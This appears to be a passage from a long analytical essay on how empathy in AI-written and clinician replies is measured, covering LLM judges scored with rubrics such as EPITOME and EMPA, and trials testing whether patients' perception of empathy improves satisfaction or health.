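Cavalier and colleagues expect patients to get used to AI-generated messages and care less about who wrote them. Yin's team found that people with more positive attitudes to AI penalised it less, and Wakslak wondered whether the penalty would shrink as more people came to feel that way. Both experiments date from the early years of chatbots, when many participants would have had little experience of them.

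Festor and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the earlier findings and offer growing familiarity with AI as one explanation. In their first experiment, none of the label effects was statistically significant. But they used a strict threshold (p < 0.01), and all eight average ratings were lower under the AI label than under the human label, by 0.04 to 0.22 points. Nearly a third of the participants also couldn't recall their instructions afterwards. In the second experiment, which made the label impossible to miss, ratings of satisfaction and emotional empathy were significantly lower under the AI label. Ratings of motivation to help were also lower, but the difference narrowly missed the threshold (p = 0.012). An easily missed label therefore explains the first result at least as well as a change in public attitudes does.

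More direct evidence comes from an interview with Wenger and Cameron in Penn State's *Q&A* (2026). Cameron says one might expect frequent users of AI to be more willing to choose its empathy, "but we don't tend to see that." This counts against the simplest version of the familiarity argument, though it compares different people at one time instead of following the same people as they get used to a chatbot. Someone can also use a model every day for spreadsheets without coming to value its empathy.

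Knowing that a model is replying may even help in some situations. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies, with 3,341 employed Americans, of support after minor upsets such as a rude remark. People who received support from an AI, or believed they had, worried less about being judged than those with a human supporter, and this improved their well-being. They also expected little empathy from an AI, so its replies were more likely to exceed their expectations. A patient with an embarrassing symptom might feel the same relief, although the studies didn't cover serious problems and measured well-being only immediately afterwards. The benefit from exceeding expectations could also shrink as people come to expect warm replies from a model.

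The gap between ratings of replies labeled human and those labeled AI could shrink because people rate AI replies higher, but also because they rate human replies lower, suspecting that a model wrote those too. Perry, who worked on the studies with Rubin, worries about a drop in ratings of human replies. "The more we rely on AI, the more our words risk feeling hollow," she says in BFHU's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*. If that happens, a patient may give a doctor who spent ten minutes on a kind message no more credit than they would give the software.

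## Empathy scores given by other models

The ratings described so far came from people, who are slow and expensive to recruit. Developers who want to compare dozens of models on thousands of replies often have another language model, which researchers call an LLM judge, do the scoring.

The judge model receives a prompt containing the person's message, the reply, and a rubric that defines each score. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) prints its full prompt, which asks for a whole number from 1 to 5 and a brief reason. Blunt replies get a 1, generic sympathy gets a 2, and replies that are "highly compassionate, validating, nuanced, and emotionally precise" get a 5. The prompt also tells the judge not to confuse empathy with correctness, safety or detail. The team tried five prompts and kept the one whose scores agreed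 best with human ratings of answers to mental health questions (a weighted kappa of 0.76). That figure is probably a little high, because the best of five prompts on one set of answers will tend to do slightly worse on the next.

A different rubric can give the same reply a different score. *ComPASS* (2026), a paper on AI companions, also scores replies from 1 to 5, but it gives a polite "one-size-fits-all" reply a 3. A 5 requires more than comfort, such as an incisive analysis of the problem. "I'm sorry to hear that, it must be hard" could therefore get a 2 from one judge and a 3 from the other, even if both applied their rubrics perfectly.

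### Scoring a reply with EPITOME

Many researchers use a rubric called EPITOME, which predates ChatGPT. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020), in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*, designed it for online forums where people with mental health problems support each other. It gives a reply 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong) for each of three things:

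- **Emotional reactions** express warmth, compassion or concern. "Everything will be fine" is weak because it only hints at a feeling. "I feel really sad for you" is strong because it names one.
- **Interpretations** communicate an understanding of what the person feels or has been through. "I understand how you feel" is weak, and "This must be terrifying" is strong.
- **Explorations** ask about feelings or experiences that the person hasn't mentioned. "What happened?" is weak, and "Are you feeling alone right now?" is strong.

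Suppose the woman with three weeks of headaches writes to her clinic that she can't sleep while waiting for her scan result. Someone replies, "I'm sure it will turn out fine. Waiting for that result must be terrifying. How are things otherwise? Try to avoid screens before bed."

The first sentence is a weak emotional reaction (1) because it is reassuring but doesn't say what the writer feels. The second is a strong interpretation (2). The question is a weak exploration (1) because it is generic. The tip about screens adds nothing to the score because EPITOME doesn't count advice or facts as empathy. The total is 4 out of 6.

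A 17-word reply can get full marks: "I feel so sad for you. This must be terrifying. Are you afraid that it's a tumour?" The reply "Your scan is clear, and these are tension headaches" scores 0, though it is presumably the one the patient most wants.

Some evidence suggests that recipients care about what EPITOME counts. Sharma and colleagues trained a small language model to apply the scheme to 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife, a peer support network, where replies averaged 1.09 out of 6. People were 79% more likely to start following a helper after a reply that scored at least 1 than after one that scored 0. Strong empathy also went with 45% more likes, except that strong explorations got 44% fewer likes and 47% more replies, presumably because people answer a question instead of liking it. The total out of 6 therefore combines things that recipients respond to differently. Helpers who write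 sympathetic replies may also differ in other ways, so the scores may not explain the follows and likes.

### The judge as a coder

A model that applies EPITOME produces coded empathy, like the coders who applied VR-CoDES to the students in Geneva, but much faster. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments*, Chen, Swartz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to code transcripts of about 1,600 therapy sessions, which would have taken human coders years. To check the model's coding, they had three trained students code 50 remarks for each component. The table gives intraclass correlations, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect.

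| EPITOME component | Students with each other | Model with students |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Interpretations | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Explorations | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The model had the most trouble where the students did. Using a model speeds up coding, but it doesn't clarify a vague definition or show the coder what the client felt. In the same study, the model also rated the rapport between therapist and client, but its ratings did not predict how much clients disclosed in the next session. One explanation the researchers offer is that the model rated rapport as an outside observer would, and observers' and clients' views of the relationship are not strongly related.

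Models may also score a reply without considering the message it answers, a mistake that careful human coders don't make. *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language* (2025) cites a finding that models tend to do this, and the 2020 results are consistent with it. When Sharma and colleagues retrained their model without the original posts, its accuracy fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. A model that uses only the reply would give "This must be terrifying" a 2 even if the person had written that she was bored. Today's models process text far better than that one, but a developer can easily check for the problem by pairing replies with the wrong messages and seeing whether the scores drop.

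### How closely judges match experts

The most careful comparison is by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They took 50 conversations from each of four collections, in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help. Each collection came with its own questions about the helper's replies, 21 in all. Three communication specialists, all co-authors, answered these questions for every conversation, as did Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lay people had already answered the same questions.

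Many studies treat the experts' answers as correct and count how often the model matches them. Kumar and colleagues instead measured how well the experts agreed with each other, which shows how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from a model. The table gives weighted kappas for six of the questions and the median for all 21.

| What the question asked about | Pairs of experts | Experts and Gemini | Experts and lay people |
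|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions (EPITOME) | 0.35 to 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.26 to 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.74 to 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Understanding the person's feelings (single empathy item) | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
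| Median of all 21 questions | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

It looks as if Gemini agrees with the experts slightly better than they agree with each other. But the table compares Gemini with the median of three experts' answers, which is steadier than one expert's. If kappas behave roughly like correlations, a fourth expert as good as the others would agree with the three combined at about

0.58 / √((1 + 2 × 0.58) / 3) ≈ 0.68

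so Gemini's 0.60 is somewhat worse than another expert would manage. Its prompt also included three examples that experts had already scored. That is still a good result, and much better than the lay raters'.

Gemini did well at judging things that are visible in the text, such as whether the helper asked questions. It did poorly on the one question about whether the helper understood the person's feelings, which is the closest of the 21 to the one-item ratings in most studies of chatbots and doctors. It did worst at noticing when a helper dismissed someone's emotions, which may well be the main thing a developer wants a judge for. In one conversation, the helper said, "Yea, we all wish things were different." The experts considered this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as one everybody has. One lay rater agreed, but another took it as validation.

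Some of these conversations came from the experiment in which people described their own situations aloud and later rated the replies, so Kumar and colleagues could also compare observers' ratings with the recipients'. Lay people's ratings agreed with the recipients' at a median kappa of 0.33, and experts' ratings at 0.11. They suggest that lay people and recipients may both rate generously, which would raise their kappa. Either way, a judge that imitates experts well could still predict poorly whether the person who asked for help felt understood.

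### When models agree with one another

Some developers no longer use human ratings as a standard. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 49 models on emotional support conversations. Their criteria included naming what the user feels and holding back advice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the main judge. In one check, Claude and three models from other companies applied the rubric to 74 real conversations between people. Claude's scores correlated with those of the other three at 0.75 to 0.85.

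These correlations suggest that the scores don't depend on the quirks of one company's model. With 74 conversations, the true value of the lowest correlation is probably between about 0.63 and 0.83.

But agreement among models can't show that the scores track what people experience. All four judges applied the same rubric, and they could agree closely even if its criteria were wrong. Suppose each judge's score is the sum of a preference that all the models share and some independent noise. If the shared preference accounts for three-quarters of the variation in each score, any two judges' scores will correlate at 0.75, whether that preference is for replies that make people feel understood or for fluent paragraphs that begin by restating the problem. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and developers train them towards similar kinds of answer, so they very likely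 share some preferences.

One question in the rubric, about contradictions, didn't make clear whether 10 meant many contradictions or none. Claude gave 222 conversations at least an 8 on it, and GPT-5.4 gave 218 of those less than a 3. Huang and colleagues found the mistake because the two models read the question differently. If both had misread it in the same way, they would have agreed almost perfectly, and their agreement would have looked like evidence for the rubric.

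The comparison with people gave much weaker results. On 65 real support conversations, the rubric's scores correlated at 0.40 with helpers' ratings of the relevance of their own replies. Kendall's tau, which handles tied ratings better but usually runs lower, was 0.15. The same data include help-seekers' ratings of the helper's empathy, which would have been a better comparison.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot infer from the 0.40 that the rubric measures what people care about. They argue in its defence that human raters correlate with each other at only about 0.45, so there is no stable human standard to meet. If that disagreement were random, the average of ten such raters would have a reliability of about 0.89 by the Spearman–Brown formula. But they say that people of different backgrounds and cultures disagree systematically, and that averaging hides this. That is a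 good reason not to treat a panel's average as the truth about empathy, but it seems an odd reason to replace people with models, which have no experience of being comforted to draw on. Disagreement among observers also doesn't undermine the recipient's own rating of whether she felt understood.

Their work makes a good case against relying on one overall score. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32 points on a ten-point scale, while the score for holding back advice fell by 2.44. Telling GPT-5 to listen rather than solve the problem raised that score by 3.46 points with Claude as the judge, more than twice the increases of 1.67 and 1.50 with two other judges.

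### Testing judges against people's preferences

Shi and colleagues returned to human ratings in October 2026. Their paper is mainly about whether training models to be warm makes them less accurate, but they needed a trustworthy measure of empathy to study this. They noticed that people give very different scores to the same text but tend to agree on which of two replies is more empathic, so they tested judges on pairs of replies.

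For each question, GPT-4o wrote an empathetic reply and an unempathetic one of similar length and content, and a smaller model wrote a short neutral reply. Three to five people rated each reply, and the median rating determined how the replies ranked. Every evaluator then had to compare the empathetic reply with each of the other two and pick the more empathetic one each time.

| Evaluator | Everyday questions | Questions with a correct answer | Overall |
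|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77% | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 85% | 78% |
| Best small model trained for the task | 76% | 83% | 78% |
| Older automatic warmth score | 25% | 44% | 31% |

The older warmth score performed worse than chance on pairs without ties, so any study that relied on it should be rechecked. The small model did as well as GPT-4o and costs far less to run.

Half the pairs were easy, which makes an overall score of 80% less reassuring. A judge that preferred longer replies would pick the empathetic reply over the short one in every easy pair. If it guessed on the rest, it would score 75% overall, assuming that the human raters also always favoured the empathetic reply over the short one. If Gemini got all the easy pairs right, it got only about 59% of the hard ones. Some of its errors would come from random noise in the human ratings, which no judge could predict.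 But Shi and colleagues also report that GPT-4o and Gemini detect large differences in empathy and are less reliable on subtle ones. A developer comparing two good models will mostly face subtle differences.

The evaluators also gave conflicting scores when Shi and colleagues used them. After training that matched its tone to the topic, a version of the Qwen model scored higher on one evaluator and lower on the other five.

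### Scoring a whole conversation

All these judges can reward a reply for sounding kind even if it does nothing for the person. *EMPA* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this by scoring how far a whole conversation meets one person's needs. Language models play every part. One plays the user, following a card that describes the person's character, history, needs and how readily they accept comfort. The model being tested talks to this user. A judge regularly marks whether the recent replies helped or made things worse, quoting evidence, and a director adjusts the conversation or ends it.

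The judge marks three kinds of help: understanding the problem (cognitive), feeling accepted (affective) and feeling able to act (proactive). EMPA treats the user's unmet needs as a point in three dimensions, P, with zero meaning that all is well. If v is the judge's marks for the latest replies, their score is

ΔE = v · (−P / ‖P‖)

which measures how far the replies moved the user straight towards zero.

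A man who fully understands his situation but badly needs comfort and some help to act might have P = (0, −4, −3), so the direction he needs is (0, 0.8, 0.6). An excellent analysis of his problem, marked (3, 0, 0), scores 0. Comfort marked (0, 2, 0) scores 1.6. Replies that comfort him a little but leave him feeling helpless, marked (0, 1, −2), score 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. The paper describes this in terms of energy and work, but it is a weighted sum in which the person's needs set the weights. A conversation succeeds if the total is high enough and the user either ends up near zero or receives consistently well-aimed support.

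To test whether EMPA penalises formulaic empathy, Zhang and colleagues replaced 98 replies with emotional platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The EMPA score fell in 82% of cases, by 4.36 points on average. According to one table, an LLM judge without a rubric scored the replacements 1.65 points higher than the originals. But the text gives the same figures for a different measure, the strength of a reply regardless of its direction, so it isn't clear which of the two scores rose.

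In the other test, the researchers kept 251 replies unchanged and reversed some of the user's priorities. Replies that suited the old priorities should then score lower, and 72.5% did. The average drop was 1.22 points but the median was 0.17, so many scores hardly moved. Some of the drop may be regression to the mean, because they had selected replies with positive scores, and an inconsistent judge would tend to score those lower the second time anyway.

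Both tests compare EMPA's scores with what its designers expected, not with anyone's experience. The hollow replies were also deliberately bad. The templated replies that people in the Reddit study rated above human ones at least restated the person's problem, and it's unclear how EMPA would score them. If it scored them badly, the simulated user couldn't show whether EMPA or the raters were right, because its needs are whatever the card says. Real people could fill in the card for themselves, talk to the model for a few weeks, and then say whether it had helped.

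## Whether perceived empathy predicts health or only satisfaction

Unlike simulated users, patients can get better or worse, and researchers have long studied whether patients do better when they find their clinicians empathic. Doing better could mean less pain, lower blood sugar or a longer life, or it could mean only being happier with the visit. Satisfaction is the easiest to measure because patients can report it on a form as they leave.

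*The effect of practitioner empathy on patient satisfaction* (Keshtkar, Madigan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 14 randomised trials with 1,986 patients. The practitioners included family doctors, anaesthetists, nurses and psychologists. In every trial, the satisfaction results favoured the group that received more empathy. If empathy made no difference and each trial were equally likely to favour either group, all 14 would favour the higher-empathy group about 1 time in 16,000 (1 in 2^14), so chance is a poor explanation.

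Bias is a better reason for doubt. Keshtkar and colleagues judged five of the trials to be at high risk of bias and had some concerns about the other nine. Researchers may also have left disappointing results unpublished. The 14 trials had only 80 practitioners in total, an average of fewer than six per trial, so in some of them one unusually likeable practitioner could have made much of the difference. The direction of the effect is believable, but the reporting was so incomplete that the reviewers couldn't draw firm conclusions about its overall size.

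### Why satisfaction and perceived empathy go together

Patients who find their doctor empathic are nearly always more satisfied, partly because empathy and satisfaction questionnaires ask about the same things. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* (Howe, Leibowitz and Crum, 2019) lists the items in the Press Ganey survey, which many American clinics use to measure satisfaction. Patients rate the provider's friendliness, concern for their worries, and explanations. The CARE empathy questionnaire covers compassion, understanding of the patient's concerns, and clear explanations. A doctor who improved only at explaining test results would probably score higher on both.

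The same patient also usually fills in the empathy and satisfaction forms at one sitting, so a halo effect or a long wait can raise or lower both scores. A correlation between them is therefore weak evidence that empathy satisfies patients.

Randomly assigning patients to more or less empathic clinicians evens out the waiting times, but the empathy and satisfaction questions still overlap. When researchers train doctors to be friendly and then ask patients about friendliness in a satisfaction survey, a higher score mainly confirms that the patients noticed. That is useful because patients don't always notice, but it adds little to a measure of perceived empathy.

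### Whether satisfied patients do better

Patient satisfaction would be more informative if it predicted better health. Keshtkar and colleagues note that studies have linked satisfaction with good outcomes, including survival and taking medicines as prescribed.

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton et al., 2012), the best-known study on the other side, analysed a national survey of nearly 52,000 American adults. The most satisfied quarter made fewer emergency department visits than the least satisfied quarter, but had more hospital admissions, spent about 9% more on health care, and had a 26% higher death rate during follow-up (hazard ratio 1.26, 95% confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53).

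Perhaps doctors please patients by agreeing to scans, drugs and operations that do them no good. Or perhaps people with serious illnesses see their doctors often, come to know them well, and are grateful. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health and chronic diseases, and the link persisted when they left out the sickest people, but a survey can't fully measure how ill someone is.

The favourable studies have the same problem in reverse, because a patient who takes her tablets faithfully and feels well may look kindly on the doctor who prescribed them. Researchers also can't assign satisfaction at random. They can only assign things that might raise it, such as training or shorter waits, which could affect health in other ways.

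So satisfaction is poor evidence of whether a patient's health has improved or worsened. It still has some value of its own, because a frightened patient who goes home feeling looked after has benefited even if her illness takes the same course.

### Patients who rate their doctors as empathic

Many studies have looked for an effect of empathy on health itself by comparing patients who happened to have different doctors.

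Confounding and reverse causation are problems for all of these comparisons. In confounding, something else, such as depression, makes a patient feel worse and also rate her doctor lower. In reverse causation, feeling worse lowers the rating. Either could produce a correlation between perceived empathy and health even if empathy had no effect on health.

*Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* (Licciardone, Tran and colleagues, 2024) followed 1,470 American adults with chronic low back pain for a year. At enrolment, the patients rated their doctors on CARE. The researchers called doctors who scored 30 or more out of 50 "very empathic" and the rest "slightly empathic". The two groups' average scores were 43.7 and 20.6.

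Patients of the very empathic doctors had less pain, with an adjusted average of 6.3 out of 10, compared with 6.7. They also had less disability (14.9 against 16.8 out of 24) and less anxiety, depression, fatigue and trouble sleeping. The adjusted standardized differences ranged from 0.21 for pain to 0.30 for disability, fatigue and how much pain interfered with daily life. These effects are small, but a 0.4-point difference that lasts for years may matter to someone in constant pain.

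It is unclear whether the doctors caused the gap in pain. When patients first rated their doctors, the adjusted gap was already 0.39 points. Over the following year it grew by about 0.01 points per quarter, which is indistinguishable from no growth. If the empathic doctors were steadily relieving pain, the gap should have widened. We would expect a constant gap if people in more pain are harder to please, or if people who rate their doctors poorly also describe their own health more negatively.

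We would also expect this if the benefit had come before the study began. About two-thirds of the patients had had back pain for more than five years, and some had presumably known their doctors for much of that time. Licciardone and colleagues therefore did not adjust for pain at enrolment, because doing so would have erased any earlier benefit. They are right about that, and they acknowledge that existing pain may have affected the ratings. But without the adjustment, the study can't show whether empathic doctors had relieved their patients' pain years earlier or whether being in pain led patients to rate their doctors as less empathic.

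The article claims that empathy was more strongly associated with good outcomes than opioids or spinal surgery were. Yet in the same analysis, patients taking opioids had 0.35 points more pain than those who weren't, even after adjustment for factors including age, education, smoking and other illnesses. Opioids may do some long-term harm, but a likelier reason is that doctors prescribe them to people in severe pain. If the adjustments didn't remove that bias from the estimate for opioids, they may not have removed a similar bias from the estimate for empathy.

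Laboratory tests avoid part of the problem, since a patient's mood can't alter her blood sample the way it alters her answers. In *Physicians' Empathy and Clinical Outcomes for Diabetic Patients* (2011), Mohammadreza Hojat and colleagues compared the records of 891 people with diabetes who saw 29 family doctors. Blood sugar was under good control in 56% of patients whose doctors had high empathy scores and 40% of those whose doctors had low scores.

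However, the doctors rated themselves on the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, and those scores barely correlate with how empathic patients find them, so the study is weak evidence about perceived empathy. Confounding is also possible, because conscientious doctors may both think of themselves as empathic and check blood sugar more diligently. Causation could also run backwards, because it is easier to feel warmly towards patients who follow your advice. With 29 doctors in three groups, one or two with unusually healthy patients could shift a group's percentage noticeably.

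For *Perception of empathy in the therapeutic encounter* (2011), David Rakel and colleagues randomly assigned 719 people with new colds to no visit, a standard visit or a warmer, more attentive one. Patients who gave their clinician a perfect 50 on CARE were ill for 5.9 days on average, compared with 7.0 for patients who gave a lower score. The patients who gave perfect scores also had a larger rise in an immune signalling protein in their nasal fluid, which a habit of giving generous ratings would not explain.

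The trial randomly assigned patients to different kinds of visit, but the comparison between 5.9 and 7.0 days is between patients who gave a perfect score and those who didn't, so it isn't randomised. Patients rated the clinician before their colds ended, which rules out the simplest form of reverse causation, where a quick recovery makes patients rate the clinician more highly out of gratitude. But patients with mild colds may be in a better mood at the appointment, and cheerful people may both give perfect scores and notice fewer symptoms.

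### Trials of more empathic consultations

Trials that randomly assign patients to more or less empathic clinicians avoid these problems. *Effects of empathic and positive communication in healthcare consultations* (Howick, Moscrop and colleagues, 2018) pooled seven such trials and found a standardised mean difference of 0.18 in favour of empathy (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). The paper reports this as −0.18 because a lower score means less pain. The average combines pain, anxiety and satisfaction, so it isn't purely a measure of health.

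*Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* (Smith, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) lists the result of each trial and what the clinicians learned. In the table, a positive number means patients did better with the more empathic clinicians.

| Clinicians | Patients | Training | SMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acupuncturists | Irritable bowel syndrome | 20 hours | 0.52 |
| GPs | Adults at a consultation (satisfaction) | 5 to 10 minutes, then up to 2 hours of self-monitoring | 0.35 |
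| GPs | Osteoarthritis pain | 4 hours | 0.19 |
| Oncologists | Cancer patients receiving bad news | 10 hours | 0.16 |
| Interviewers with a background in psychology | Nursing staff with back pain | Not stated | 0.13 |
| Anaesthetists | Anxiety before minor gynaecological procedures | Not stated | 0.02 |
| Acupuncturists, a nurse and a physiotherapist | Chronic pain | Not stated | −0.16 |

The two largest effects account for much of the average, and one of them is for satisfaction. The unweighted average of all seven trials is 0.17. It falls to 0.12 without the irritable bowel trial, and to 0.07 without the satisfaction trial as well. A proper analysis would weight the trials, and leaving out the largest effects always lowers an average. But satisfaction doesn't belong in an estimate of the effect on health, and the irritable bowel trial tested much more than empathy.

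Smith and colleagues write that six of the seven trials had significantly positive effects. The anaesthetists' trial can't have been one of the six, because a trial would need about 38,000 patients for an SMD of 0.02 to be statistically significant. All 28 trials in the review by Howick and colleagues had 6,017 patients in total.

Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2014), in *The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes*, set stricter rules. They excluded satisfaction and adherence because a patient can be satisfied without getting healthier. They also excluded trials in which one group had longer visits, which rules out the irritable bowel trial. Thirteen trials remained, with outcomes such as pain, blood pressure, weight loss and quitting smoking. The average effect was 0.11, small but statistically significant (p = 0.02).

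This is closer to a measure of health but further from a measure of empathy. Six of the trials tested communication skills training, three tested motivational interviewing (a technique for encouraging people to change their habits), and others tested shared decision-making or cultural competence training. Only one tested what Kelley and colleagues classify as empathic care. It appears to be the chronic pain trial in the last row of the table, where patients did slightly worse with the empathic practitioners.

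In eight of the 13 trials, the researchers also added something else, such as leaflets for patients or monthly performance reports for doctors. If patients lose weight after seeing a better communicator who also gives them a diet plan, the diet plan may have caused the weight loss. Kelley and colleagues count only five trials as "pure" tests of the relationship.

They defend the small average by pointing out that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years is only 0.06 on the same scale, and smoking's effect on men's mortality over eight years is 0.08. These comparisons are a useful warning against dismissing small numbers. But aspirin's number is small because few people in either group have a heart attack, and preventing even a few is valuable. By contrast, an effect of 0.11 on pain is a slight change in something nearly everyone in the trial has.

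### Forty-five minutes with an acupuncturist

The most impressive result comes from *Components of placebo effect*, a trial in which Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues (2008) randomly divided 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome into three groups. One group stayed on a waiting list. The other two had the same sham acupuncture twice a week, with a needle that retracts into its handle instead of piercing the skin, but their visits were very different.

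In the "limited" group, the first conversation took less than five minutes. The acupuncturist said they had read the patient's questionnaire, knew what to do, and had been "instructed not to converse with patients". In the "augmented" group, it took 45 minutes. The acupuncturist asked about the patient's symptoms, life and understanding of the illness, listened actively, and said things like "I can understand how difficult IBS must be for you". The script also called for 20 seconds of thoughtful silence and an expression of confidence in the treatment.

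After three weeks, 28% of patients on the waiting list reported adequate relief over the past week, compared with 44% in the limited group and 62% in the augmented group. The warmer visit therefore added 18 percentage points, about as much as the sham needles themselves had added. Symptom severity and quality of life also improved more in the augmented group.

Patients in the trial by Kaptchuk and colleagues thought it was testing acupuncture and didn't know that the researchers were varying the conversation. Nurses who didn't know which group a patient was in collected the answers, so patients had less reason to exaggerate out of politeness to the acupuncturist. No blood test can check what patients with irritable bowel syndrome report, but treatment for this illness is mostly meant to change the symptoms they report.

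The trial is good evidence that the way a clinician treats a patient can relieve symptoms. It is weaker evidence about empathy, because the augmented visit combined empathy with 40 more minutes of attention and a confident prediction that the treatment would work. Howe and colleagues distinguish a doctor's warmth (the doctor "gets me") from competence (the doctor "gets it"), and the acupuncturists in the augmented visits could show both. The confident prediction alone could explain much of the benefit. In the review by Howick and colleagues, trials of positive expectations had an average effect of 0.43 on psychological outcomes, mostly pain, more than twice their figure for empathy.

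Patients in the comparison group were told that the practitioner wasn't allowed to talk to them, which few doctors would say. Part of the 18-point difference may therefore be harm from an unusually cold visit rather than benefit from a warm one, and a GP who is already civil couldn't expect as large an improvement from becoming warmer.

### The Talking in Primary Care trial

*Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners* (Bishop, Becque and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial that compared training with ordinary care. The trial recruited 53 general practices in England and Wales, with 233 practitioners and 1,682 patients. The project's earlier study, *Feasibility trial of a new digital training package*, had described the planned trial as the largest of an empathy and optimism intervention in primary care.

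The researchers randomly assigned 25 practices to receive training and 28 to carry on as usual. They randomised whole practices so that trained practitioners wouldn't pass on what they had learned to colleagues in the comparison group. The training, called EMPathicO, was an online course in expressing empathy and "realistic optimism", meaning justified confidence that a treatment will help. It had three core modules, followed by exercises in which practitioners assessed their own consultations and set goals. Practitioners spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 111 of the 115 who were offered it completed all three modules.

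Nearly half of the patients (806) had muscle or joint pain of at least 4 out of 10, and the other 876 had come about something else. The researchers didn't tell patients that some practitioners had taken a course, and didn't tell practitioners which patients were in the trial. Patients answered questionnaires within a week of the consultation and again after one, three and six months.

The two main outcomes for people in pain were pain intensity and "enablement", their confidence in coping with symptoms and keeping healthy. ISRCTN's *Talking in Primary Care* (2022), the trial's registry entry, had named both in advance. As of its last edit in November 2025, it listed only a preprint for the results.

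The training made practitioners more confident. After eight weeks, trained practitioners rated their ability to convey empathy at 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.9 in the other practices. The adjusted difference was 0.78 points, more than half a standard deviation, and most of it remained at 34 weeks. Only about two-thirds of practitioners answered these questions at eight weeks, and those who liked the course may have been more willing to reply.

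Their patients reported no benefit. The table gives the results for patients with pain, 367 in the trained practices and 439 in the others.

| Outcome | Scale | Adjusted difference (training minus usual care) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain over six months | 0–10, lower is better | 0.06 | −0.19 to 0.31 |
| Enablement over six months | 1–7 | 0.17 | −0.05 to 0.40 |
| Satisfaction with the consultation | 1–7 | 0.004 | −0.20 to 0.21 |
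| Perceived empathy (CARE) | 10–50 | −0.49 | −2.82 to 1.84 |

The intervals for pain and enablement are 97.5% because the trial had two main outcomes, and the others are 95%. Among patients who had come about something else, enablement was 0.12 points lower in the trained practices, which was also not a significant difference.

This result is convincing evidence that the 81-minute online course does not meaningfully reduce patients' joint pain. At best, the course reduced pain by 0.19 points, less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and Bishop and colleagues consider about one point the smallest reduction that matters to patients.

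As a test of whether empathy relieves pain, the trial hardly got started, because patients didn't find the trained practitioners more empathic. It resembles a drug trial in which blood tests later reveal that the treatment group absorbed none of the drug. The top of the confidence interval for CARE is 1.84 points, and individual scores had a standard deviation of about 10.8, so the largest plausible increase is

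1.84 / 10.8 ≈ 0.17 standard deviations

For an individual patient, that is less than raising two of the ten items by one grade each, such as from "good" to "very good".

The back pain cohort gives an idea of how much relief such an increase could bring. Each extra CARE point there went with 0.014 points less pain. Even if empathy caused all of that association, and the training had raised CARE by the full 1.84 points, patients would have had only

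1.84 × 0.014 ≈ 0.03 points

less pain on the ten-point scale. The trial's margin of error for pain was about 0.25 points in either direction, so it had no chance of detecting this. Its result for pain would have looked much the same whether empathy relieves pain as well as the cohort suggests or not at all.

Dividing a trial's effect on the outcome by its effect on the supposed cause is a common way to estimate how much the cause matters, but the result is meaningless here. The ratio is 0.06 / −0.49, or about −0.12 points of pain for each extra CARE point, nearly nine times the association in the cohort. It is negative, suggesting that empathy relieves pain, only because patients of the trained practitioners happened to report slightly less empathy and slightly more pain. Either difference could easily have gone the other way.

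### Why patients did not notice the training

Bishop and colleagues consider five explanations for the lack of effect on patients. One is that practitioners may not have used the techniques. The researchers doubt this because practitioners described using them in consultations. But those accounts are weak evidence, since the practitioners' confidence rose without a rise in their CARE scores.

Patients may also have later seen untrained colleagues, since only 38% of eligible practitioners in a typical practice took part. That could have weakened an effect on pain at six months, but it can't explain the CARE scores, which patients gave within a week of seeing a practitioner in the trial.

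Average CARE scores in the trial ranged from 39.2 to 42.5, close to the average of 40.5 in an earlier review of 64 studies, so these practitioners weren't unusually highly rated. Their scores may still have had little room to rise, because doctors who volunteer for a trial about communication are unlikely to be the most brusque. Licciardone and colleagues found the largest differences when they compared patients of the very lowest-rated doctors with all other patients. They suggest concentrating training on those doctors, but a voluntary course may never reach them.

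The remaining two explanations are that long-standing pain has too many causes for one ten-minute consultation to change much, and that trouble getting appointments and referrals may quickly undo the benefit of a kind conversation. Both may well be true, but they mainly explain why a better consultation might not relieve pain, and patients' ratings don't show that the consultations were better.

The design of the course seems a more promising place to look. EMPathicO drew on an earlier programme for GPs, the one with an effect of 0.35 on satisfaction in the table of seven trials. That programme required doctors to film their consultations and reflect on the recordings. The requirement put practitioners off in the feasibility study, so the researchers made filming optional, and only three practitioners in the full trial did it. The acupuncturists in the irritable bowel trial had also recorded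 themselves and received feedback. A doctor who watches herself type while a patient cries may learn something that an online module can't teach her. (The anaesthetists recorded themselves too, though, and their trial found almost no effect.)

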